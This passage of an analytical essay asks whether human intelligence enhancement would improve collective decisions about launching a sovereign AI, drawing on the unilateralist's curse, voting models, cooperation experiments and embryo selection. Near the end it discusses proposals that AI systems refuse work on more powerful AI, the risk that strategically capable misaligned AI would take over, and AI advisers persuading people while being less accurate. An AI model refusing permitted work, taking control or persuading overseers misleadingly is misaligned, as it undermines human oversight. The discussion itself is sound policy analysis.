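Brain damage can drastically change a person's conduct while leaving their intelligence high. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery for a brain tumour. He still did extremely well on IQ tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. In later tests he reasoned normally about social and moral problems, even though he no longer acted sensibly in his own life.

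Much smaller interventions can alter what people want. Doctors prescribe drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, to help patients with Parkinson's disease move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients with the disease. About 17 per cent of those taking these drugs gambled, shopped, ate or sought sex compulsively, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

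Neither example involved enhancement, and in EVR's case surgeons had removed brain tissue. But both show that testing enhanced people's intelligence would not be enough to find out whether their values had changed.

Benson-Tilsen thinks uploading has the greatest potential for value drift of the methods he considers in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He explains that the structures beneath the brain's outer layer are especially important for values, and that they are more varied than the outer layer and so harder to model accurately. Engineers would copy as much of the brain as they could and fill in the missing details by seeing what worked. If they mainly tested whether the upload could reason, they might produce a brilliant mathematician who felt nothing when someone was in pain.

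The other methods start from a working human brain and modify it. A genetically enhanced child would still grow up in a family and learn to care about people in the usual way. The child would have no earlier values to drift from, but might still grow up to care about different things from everyone else. Even if only the genes for intelligence were changed, this could result from growing up among people who seemed slow and knowing that one's purpose was to save them.

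Uploading does have one advantage: engineers could run the same upload many times and inspect its workings. They could ask the upload and the original person, if still alive, thousands of moral questions and compare the answers to learn whether the upload still understood its former values. But EVR could answer such questions too, so the engineers would also have to watch what the upload did when it thought nobody would stop it.

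## How individual judgments become a collective decision

Humanity could make worse decisions about a sovereign AI than before, even if enhancement left people's values intact and made each of them a better judge of such a system. The outcome also depends on how many people can start one, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether anyone can stop them.

### When anyone can launch

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He thought a few rabbits would provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and had not, but one person's decision was enough. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

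*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Even if they all want what is best for humanity and are as likely to underestimate the benefits as to overestimate them, someone will take the step too often. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

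Suppose *N* groups could each launch the same unsafe design. Each group judges it independently and has a probability *e* of wrongly approving it. The chance that all of them reject it is (1 − *e*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

| Chance that each group wrongly approves | Groups able to launch | Chance of an unsafe launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |
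| 1% | 50 | 39% |

Making each group five times as accurate cuts the risk from 40 to 10 per cent, but almost all of that benefit disappears if five times as many groups can launch. Enhancement could easily increase both accuracy and the number of groups able to launch, since people who are better at judging designs will probably be better at building them too.

Greater accuracy can offset the risk from a growing number of actors if it improves fast enough. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful by as much as the typical error, about one actor in six will wrongly favour it, and the chance that at least one of four actors will take it is about 50 per cent. If their errors were half as large, it would take about 30 actors for the risk to reach 50 per cent.

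Fear of a rival can also prompt people to act alone. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues about the idea, which led to the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

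If a single international body controlled every launch, *N* would be 1 and there would be no curse. The enhancement proposal therefore depends on the halt lasting until the final decision, even though the enhanced people would be learning how to build a superintelligence the whole time.

### Correcting for the curse

Very rational people could avoid the curse without talking to each other. Before acting, each would ask how good the step was likely to be if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone actor should take any step that seems to have a positive value. With two actors, each should act only if the estimated value is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least equal to the typical error. Four actors who followed this rule would take the harmful step above 9 per cent of the time instead of 50. They would still take a step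 that was as beneficial as that one is harmful 94 per cent of the time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents. If so, greater intelligence could help a good deal, because few people would think to correct for the curse unaided. But each actor also has to know roughly how many others could act and how they would decide, which is difficult if some are working in secret. Bostrom and colleagues think humans usually cannot do the full calculation.

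*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with elected policymakers, doctors and others, which suggest that people usually allow too little for what others might know and often act on their own information. Some participants held back because they didn't want to be solely responsible for a disaster, especially when the stakes were high and only a few people could act. That is mildly reassuring about a superintelligence, provided that few people could build one.

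People don't need unusual intelligence to follow a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, though that person could still make mistakes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

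One objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. They say that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little more unilateral action did them good.

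Neither reply shows that the objection is wrong about the past. Even so, a society can benefit from many mavericks only if it survives the worst mistake any of them makes. Societies survived mistaken leaks of documents, but they would not survive an unsafe sovereign AI.

### Voting and shared mistakes

A vote uses many people's judgments instead of the most optimistic person's. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If eleven such voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time.

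It is crucial that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on 30 per cent of questions all eleven make the same judgment, perhaps because they learned from the same teacher, and that this judgment is also right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is then right only about 86 per cent of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 91 per cent.

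| Each of the 11 judges is right | Always independent | Share one judgment on 30% of questions | Share one judgment on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 92% | 86% | 79% |
| 80% of the time | 99% | 93% | 88% |

Enhancement might raise each judge's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent but make the judges think more alike. If they shared a judgment on 60 per cent of questions, the enhanced committee would be right 88 per cent of the time. A committee of unenhanced but independent judges would be right 92 per cent of the time.

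A bare majority is also too low a bar for a launch, because it gives equal weight to an unsafe launch and an unnecessary wait. In the earlier worked example, one design in five was safe and waiting was worth 0.9. Eleven independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time should launch only if at least eight approve. The chance that the design was safe would be 76 per cent with seven approvals and 95 per cent with eight.

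Giving every member a veto would guard against unsafe launches even better, but it would also block more safe ones. If ten members each independently reject a safe design 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them will block it about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes, including those in the United Nations Security Council, as another form of the unilateralist's curse. A wrong veto is less serious than a wrong launch, because the members can vote again next year, but a body that never approved anything would tempt impatient governments to go ahead without it.

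### Intelligence and cooperation

An agreement not to launch would have to hold for decades, although each government or research team might gain by breaking it. The earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma give some idea of whether intelligence would help. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the working paper behind their 2019 article, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) recruited 792 people, mostly students. In the main experiment, they tested participants' intelligence with abstract patterns, split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group, and had them play the game only within their own group. They did not tell participants how they had formed the groups.

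If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both cheated, each earned 25. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the same two people had a 75 per cent chance of playing another.

Cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and ended at about 40 per cent in the others. The lower scorers more often cheated just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them far more later. In a game where cheating brought no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated equally well.

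When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The shorter expected length of the game helps to explain this. Suppose a player can either always cheat or cooperate until the other player cheats. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, a pair plays four rounds on average, and cooperating earns more on average than cheating if the chance that the other player will also cooperate is above 16 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, a pair plays two rounds on average, and the chance that the other player will cooperate must be above 38 per cent.

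More intelligent leaders might therefore maintain a halt more reliably as long as they expected to need one another for many years. The agreement would be weakest just before a launch, when they might soon stop needing one another.

Mixed groups in the experiments cooperated about as much as the higher-scoring groups. Proto and colleagues suggest that the more intelligent players taught the others to cooperate by punishing them for cheating. That is encouraging if enhanced and ordinary people have to work together.

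But the players in the mixed groups did not know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran similar games with 430 people in Germany and showed some of them their own score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that they had scored higher than their partner made players about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating. The bigger the gap in scores, the less they cooperated. It was less clear how the lower scorers reacted.

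In a second game, the two players earned something only if they agreed on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. When the scores were visible, the higher scorers pressed harder for the outcome they preferred. Pairs agreed less often overall, so the lower scorers got their preferred outcome less often, and the higher scorers did not get theirs more often. When the researchers made the two outcomes more unequal, the higher scorers were more willing to give way.

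These players were students whose test scores differed by a few points. Enhanced people would be far more able than almost everyone they negotiated with, and both sides would know it. If the experiment's result applies to enhanced people, they would trust ordinary people less than they should, but nobody knows by how much.

### Are groups of intelligent people intelligent?

A research team also has to pool what its members know. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes how 699 people in 192 small groups did on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. But this group intelligence correlated only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of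 the most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with how well the members could read other people's emotions.

Later researchers disputed both halves of this finding. In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes evidence that groups working online may have no such general ability.

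The expected benefit of enhancement depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right. In randomly formed groups of three, average IQ has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so raising every member by 45 points would raise the group's average by about five standard deviations. If average IQ correlates with group performance at 0.15, the predicted gain in performance is 0.8 standard deviations. If IQ accounts for 80 per cent of the differences in group performance, the correlation is about 0.9 and the predicted gain is 4.6 standard deviations. Both predictions go far beyond the data. Neither study tested whether groups can stop themselves from doing something their members have worked towards for years.

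### A close-knit group of geniuses

Benson-Tilsen writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a first generation of enhanced people might become a single community, because they would have a lot in common and few other people could follow their conversations. Talking mainly to each other might lead them to make the same mistakes about AI, and they might criticise each other less once they had begun to take positions as a group. He also worries that many of them could end up in AI research, particularly if AI companies tried to recruit them.

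Genetic enhancement might make the problem worse if parents chose from the same list of gene variants and sent their children to the same few schools. Copies of one upload would be the extreme case, since a thousand of them could all overlook the same flaw.

A large group may be little more reliable than a small one if its members make similar errors. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the average opinion of either 200 or 10,000 enhanced researchers would be about as reliable as that of five independent ones.

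If 190 of the 200 most intelligent people alive said a design was safe, most people would probably believe them. Benson-Tilsen thinks society might trust people with enhanced intelligence too much, and that they could then persuade it, sincerely but wrongly, to let them build a superintelligence.

Deference would often be sensible. A patient who overrules ten doctors is usually making a mistake, and if the enhanced people really were better judges, ignoring them would lead to worse decisions. But before a first launch, people would have no earlier cases to check the experts' judgment against, and Benson-Tilsen fears that ordinary people would find it hard even to understand what the enhanced people were doing.

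He thinks society might be worse at influencing them in other ways. Arguments that persuade today's researchers of the danger might not persuade people who think very differently. Extremely intelligent children might also grow up without enough peers or suitable work, and conclude that society was too foolish for its rules to deserve respect. If other people persecuted them, they might become more selfish or reckless.

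In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he is more hopeful about this. He suspects that some very clever children are drawn to AI today partly because they have few peers and look for ambitious projects that need nobody else's cooperation or permission. With many equally able friends, they might prefer to do science together. He admits that this is speculative, and it is in tension with his worry about a close-knit community, because friendships that made enhanced people less lonely could also make their opinions less independent.

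### Research outrunning regulation

Even if most enhanced people were careful, enhancement might help AI researchers more than it helped the officials trying to restrain them. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes between research that scales up existing methods in huge data centres and research that looks for new ideas, much of which people can do with ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen guesses that enhancement would directly speed up the second kind more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Inspectors would also find the second kind harder to detect, or even to define.

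Regulation depends less on brilliant ideas than research does. Somebody has to explain the danger of superintelligence to voters and officials, who need time to take it in while they deal with many other problems. Most of them would be too old to benefit from genetic enhancement. A country could therefore have a generation of extraordinary researchers and still make laws at its usual speed.

A modest imbalance between how much enhancement speeds up builders and inspectors could have large effects. Suppose a secret project needs five years to build a superintelligence, and inspectors have the same chance of finding it each month, taking two years on average. The project has about an 8 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If enhancement cut the building time to one year and the inspectors got no faster, that chance would rise to 61 per cent. If the inspectors became twice as fast, it would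 still be 37 per cent. It would return to 8 per cent only if the inspectors, like the builders, became five times as fast.

Enhancement might also weaken the halt before any enhanced child had grown up. A government whose rivals were raising enhanced children might hurry to build AI first, especially if the rivals refused to share the enhancement technology. AI companies might do the same for fear that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down. And if many countries tried to ban enhancement, those that defied the ban might also be the most likely to defy limits on AI.

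Benson-Tilsen answers in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that a more capable society would be richer and could spare more people and money for inspections, treaties and better institutions. This could work because governments can hire enhanced people too, but they would have to recruit them deliberately and pay enough to compete with other employers.

### Who should have access

Yudkowsky and Soares want to start with visibly altruistic people, which implies that somebody chooses them. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. He thinks restricting it to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught, and would justifiably cause conflict. Companies already screen embryos so that parents can reduce their children's risk of disease, and the same technology could raise intelligence. Society therefore has a strong interest in equal access, at least once the expensive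 early stage of development is over.

He also makes a political argument for open access. Societies usually restrain dangerous people because most members disapprove of them and are strong enough to act. If only a few people have a powerful new technology, they may escape this restraint, or an unscrupulous minority may seize it. If everyone has the technology, the majority gains as much power as the people it needs to restrain.

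This works well against a dictator, who needs many people to obey, but less well against a small group that can secretly build a superintelligence, because a majority can't stop something it doesn't know about. Open access would let more people launch a superintelligence, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Restricted access would keep that number small, but the few would be more likely to share mistakes and to favour their own interests. So open access is safer only if the halt is strong enough to stop individuals as well as companies.

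Genetic enhancement would also take a long time to become widespread, even if it were open to everyone. About 130 million babies are born each year. If one in a hundred were enhanced, there would be 26 million enhanced people after twenty years, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. The first parents to use the technology might also be unusual. Benson-Tilsen suggests they could be overconfident or impatient with rules, and might enlist their children in their own causes. Even under the fairest policy, only a small and unrepresentative minority would understand the first designs for a sovereign AI, though the consequences would affect everyone.

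### Deciding for everyone else

Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should vote on a step that only a few people can take. One advantage of limiting the vote to those few is that they are usually easy to identify. But this limit may bias the result, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. For example, an enhanced person who considered sovereign AI too dangerous might have become a doctor, and so would have no vote on launching it.

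The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to act favour acting, but almost all of the millions they would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to ask the millions, but leave the question open. They also suggest excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that person would influence the others without giving up anything.

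Knowing more than other people does not in itself give anyone the right to rule them, though supporters of rule by the enhanced might reply that the best judges should decide. A doctor may know which operation would save a patient and still need the patient's consent. The comparison is imperfect, because eight billion people cannot each choose separately whether to live in a world with a superintelligence. If a few could block it, they would impose their choice on everyone else, including people dying of diseases it might cure. Future people would have no vote under any system.

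No arrangement is neutral, then, but some would be easier to defend than others. Enhanced people have a better claim to estimate how safe a design is than to decide how much risk others should accept, since more intelligence may not give them better values. Representatives of the public could set the required level of safety in advance, and enhanced people could judge whether a design met it.

Even then, the public would depend on an estimate it couldn't check. Suppose voters required a 90 per cent chance of safety, and the enhanced researchers honestly reported 95 per cent when the evidence justified only 80. The voters would approve the launch through a fair procedure, although by their own standard they should have waited.

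## Which enhancements would most improve the collective decision

A group could improve its judgment by raising its members' intelligence, training them, changing its decision rules, or using machines to help. Each of these methods corrects a different weakness, and while some already exist, others may take half a century to develop.

### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection, the simplest genetic method. A clinic fertilises several eggs. The company reads each embryo's DNA and predicts the child's IQ by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

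In September 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one raises expected IQ by about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

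Nucleus's figures imply that predicted IQ has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the 7 points. The best of three gives only 4 points and the better of two 2.6. Many couples get just two or three viable embryos per cycle, as Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) points out. Even a hundred embryos would give only about 12 points. Better data would not add much either. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo selection* that even a perfect score based on common variants would gain about 9 points with ten embryos.

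The predictions are hard to check. A score can seem more accurate than it is because parents shape their children's home environment as well as passing on genes. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* finds that this effect is especially strong for cognitive and educational traits. Companies therefore test their scores on siblings. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), Nucleus says its score explains 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings, compared with 43 per cent for height. Researchers at another company published a similar figure for intelligence in a psychology journal but kept their scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot fully verify the result.

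The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) opposes offering any such screening to patients for now. Its ethics committee warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that one gene can affect several traits, so parents who select for one trait may unintentionally change others.

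Even if Nucleus is right, a gain of 7 IQ points would hardly affect the deployment decision. If the correlation between ability and accuracy in the forecasting tournament is causal, 7 points would lift an average forecaster to about the 54th percentile for accuracy. Only 2.8 per cent of American babies are conceived by IVF. If all of them gained the full 7 points, the number of American children with IQs above 145 would rise by about 9 per cent.

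### Stronger genetic methods

Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he considers ways to build up favourable genetic variants in a cell before it becomes an embryo, either by editing its DNA or by repeating selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory. He calculates that such methods could add about 50 IQ points, using genetic scores that explain 12 per cent of the variation in IQ.

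The children of average parents would then average 150, and about one in 20,000 would reach his target of 205. If Nucleus's newer score is as good as the company says, the same amount of selection would add about 65 points, and roughly one child in 600 would reach 205. These estimates assume that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range seen in anyone ever tested.

The main obstacle is that scientists cannot yet reliably give laboratory-grown cells the chemical marks that sperm and eggs carry on their DNA, which a fertilised egg needs to develop normally. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells. About 9 per cent of the eggs it fertilised grew into early embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes.

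Commenters on *New cause area* worry that genes for high intelligence might also make people less sociable or less mentally healthy. Benson-Tilsen replies that most of the evidence suggests the opposite. IQ has a slight positive correlation with autism (about 0.2), but most mental disorders are less common among people with high IQs. He adds that parents could select against autism risk at the same time. This is reasonably reassuring about gains of 10 or 20 IQ points, but much less so about gains of 100.

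Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid waiting for children to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen thinks it could add at most 30 to 45 IQ points, because many genes act only before adulthood and the edits would miss many cells. Editing tools also damage DNA.

Removing lead from paint and other products would be far cheaper. A commenter on *New cause area* claims that one charity raises IQ this way for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen supports such work, but it prevents the loss of ability from lead poisoning and does not create new geniuses.

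### Whether biology is too slow

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052 or 2053. If AGI arrives within 15 years, enhanced children will still be at school. The stronger methods are also not ready. Another commenter on *New cause area* therefore considers enhancement a secondary strategy at best.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that enhancement would then come too late, unless governments halt AI first. But he thinks nobody should be more than 80 per cent sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He also argues that people who neglect slow methods now will regret it in ten years.

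Suppose the chance that someone builds a lethal AI is the same every year, and that enhancement would end the danger for good. Having enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points if the yearly risk is 5 per cent, and by about 1 point if it is 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the gain is only about a hundredth of a point, because humanity would almost certainly be dead before either date. The reply therefore holds for people with moderately short timelines, but not for those who expect AGI within a few years and no halt. If enhancement had only a one in four chance of ending the danger, each gain would be a quarter as large.

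He doubts that methods for adults would be much quicker. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people already alive, but researchers testing a new brain implant must develop it, wait perhaps a year for results and then try again. Several rounds could easily take decades.

How soon an enhancement works would matter even if a halt succeeded, because the halt could later collapse. If a halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 96 per cent chance of lasting two years, 60 per cent of lasting 25 and 45 per cent of lasting 40. An enhancement that improves judgment within two years is therefore much more likely to be in place before the halt collapses than one that takes decades.

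### What uploading would add

Uploading is probably further away. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do. Thinking depends on changes inside neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and Benson-Tilsen stresses that scientists know little about these changes.

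The first benefits of uploading would be speed and numbers. An upload running 100 times faster than a person could do 40 years of thinking in five months, and engineers could make a thousand copies of it. But faster thinking would not make a poor judge better unless the extra time led to better evidence. Copies would help with tasks that people can divide up, such as checking the steps of a long proof, but would add little to a vote because they would share the original's blind spots.

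Calibration might be easier to test in an uploaded mind. Engineers could give the same question to a hundred fresh copies, vary how they presented the evidence and see how much the answers changed. If half the copies approved a design and half rejected it, nobody should rely on any one copy's answer. Agreement would show that the copies were consistent, but they could still all be wrong.

Apart from value drift, the main drawback of emulation is that it could undermine the halt. Benson-Tilsen warns that a partly successful emulation could be a major advance towards AGI, since engineers could make it larger than a skull would allow.

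### Training and teams

Teaching people to forecast is much less ambitious, but researchers have tested it in randomised experiments. The Good Judgment Project assigned some of its forecasters to a course that taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years.

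Working in teams helped more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then put the best 2 per cent of its forecasters into elite teams, whose members became about 50 per cent more accurate on average. Training, teamwork and elite teams all improved calibration and the ability to separate events that would happen from those that would not, which is close to discrimination.

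In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that these methods worked mainly by reducing random error, and less by removing bias or adding information. Averaging many people's estimates also reduces random error, so a committee that already does this would gain less from training its members. Neither training nor averaging does much to correct an error that everyone shares.

Training against bias has also shown some promise. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave graduate students a single session designed to reduce confirmation bias, either before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. Those trained beforehand less often chose the risky option that the incomplete data seemed to support. Nobody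 had told them that the case tested for bias, which makes the result more relevant to real decisions than most laboratory studies.

But these students spent only an afternoon deciding about a fictional race. No experiment shows that training would still work on people who had spent twenty years building what they were judging. A course might also make them overconfident, if they took a good record of predicting elections as proof that they could judge superintelligence.

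### Drugs and meditation

Training people to forecast will not help if the danger lies in their motives. Persson and Savulescu hoped science might make people more moral, and a few trials have tested drugs that affect social behaviour.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, looked promising at first. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave it to men as a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Forty-five per cent of those who took it handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of those given a placebo. That comparison involved only 58 people, and when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 in 2020, they found no overall effect. Between the two studies, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, which would be undesirable in someone choosing a superintelligence's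 goals.

With some other drugs, it is hard to say whether the effect is an improvement. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Some philosophers would call that a moral improvement and others a mistake. Someone affected this way might refuse to launch a sovereign AI that carried a small risk of disaster, even if it would save millions of lives.

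Meditation has a similar record. A 2018 review by Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found that meditation made people more compassionate only in studies where the comparison group did nothing or the meditation teacher was a co-author.

So no drug yet exists that a committee could usefully take. Even one that reliably made people kinder for an afternoon would help little with a decision that takes years. One commenter on *New cause area* suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement. That would require a moral enhancement that works and agreement on what it should do.

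### Procedures

Better procedures can improve the decision without making anyone wiser. In the worked example, a judge with a *d* of 1 approved only one safe design in a thousand. If several such judges score a design independently and average their scores, *d* grows with the square root of their number, because their random errors partly cancel. Nine judges would have a combined *d* of 3, the same improvement that enhancement was supposed to bring.

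The judges' errors would not be fully independent. If each judge has a *d* of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, no number of judges can raise the group's *d* above about 2.2. A group at that limit would still approve about 31 per cent of safe designs and only 0.3 per cent of unsafe ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is 1.4. Suppose that enhancement raised each judge's *d* from 1 to 1.5 but also made the judges more alike, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5. A large group would then have a *d* of about 2.1, slightly worse than before. Choosing judges with different training, and having them write down their estimates before they talk, could therefore improve the group's decisions as much as a considerable gain in intelligence.

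Averaging people's answers can be more accurate if they first discuss the questions in small groups. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Small groups then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 original estimates. Discussion helps less when people begin with firm and opposed theories. For example, months of argument about AI risk hardly changed the minds of the experts and superforecasters.

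A committee could also pay people to attack a design. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups of business students made better recommendations when some members had to challenge the others' assumptions, although groups that sought consensus got on better. But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed made others think more widely than someone assigned to disagree. A review panel should therefore include researchers who expect the design to fail, and reward them for finding flaws.

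Ordinary citizens could help set the required level of safety. In 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss policy, with help from balanced briefing papers and experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive questions. This result suggests that people can deliberate about whose interests count even when they can't check the technical evidence.

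The main weakness of all these procedures is that they can only combine abilities people already have. If nobody can tell a safe design from an unsafe one, *d* is 0 for each judge and for any group of judges. Good procedures would then lead people to reject every design, which is better than a reckless launch but would prevent them from ever launching a safe sovereign AI.

### AI advisers

AI systems are available now and might supply abilities that people lack. In the post *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai proposes deliberately training AI systems to be better at strategy. They might then conclude that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself while nobody understands alignment well enough, and help people arrange a pause.

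Dai previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy. He now thinks it may be easier to make them better at strategy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers can start with simpler strategic tasks that are easier to train on. But he notes that the most important strategic questions, like philosophical ones, provide little feedback, so training would depend on people's opinions of the answers.

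Some other writers want AI systems to refuse to work on more powerful AI. Dai objects that the systems might not be competent enough to see why they should, and compares them to the many human researchers who don't refuse. He also objects that companies could train the systems not to refuse. He prefers systems that advise people and leave the decision to them.

He intends the idea for people who are fairly confident that AI systems of roughly human ability will be aligned. If the systems are not aligned, being better at strategy would help them take over. One commenter adds that many people already understand the danger but can't coordinate the world. Good advice would help little unless someone with power acted on it. The commenter also fears that companies might train AI systems to underestimate the risks of further progress.

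Another commenter has suggested a safer version, in which developers build AI tools that make groups of people better at strategy instead of building AI strategists. A tool might show a committee where its members disagree, test how much a conclusion depends on one assumption, or search for precedents. People would still do the reasoning, so they would be more likely to notice a bad suggestion. However, the distinction between tools and strategists may not last, because a tool that is good enough at finding the decisive argument can already do most of what a strategist does.

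### Trials of AI help

In an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues, first published in 2024, 991 people made forecasts with the help of a chatbot. Compared with people who used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts, those whose chatbot had instructions to reason like a superforecaster were about 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. So were those whose chatbot had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the superforecaster chatbot helped more than the overconfident one.

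AI systems have become better forecasters since then. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model on its benchmark scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026.

AI can help people deliberate too. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system to write statements that all members of a group could support, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Such a system could help a committee agree on a required level of safety, but it would be dangerous if the compromise left out a serious objection.

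### Trusting the adviser

A committee that asks an AI system whether a sovereign AI is safe has to decide whether to believe the answer. Suppose that designs endorsed by a trustworthy adviser are safe 98 per cent of the time, while an untrustworthy adviser's endorsement leaves the chance at the original 20 per cent. If both advisers endorse designs equally often, and waiting is worth 0.9, the committee must be about 90 per cent sure that its adviser is trustworthy before it launches. If it is only 80 per cent sure, the chance that the design is safe is about 82 per cent. Judging the adviser requires much the same ability that the committee lacked when judging the design.

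A committee that found its AI adviser convincing would have learned little about whether the adviser was right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier study with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and another team found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

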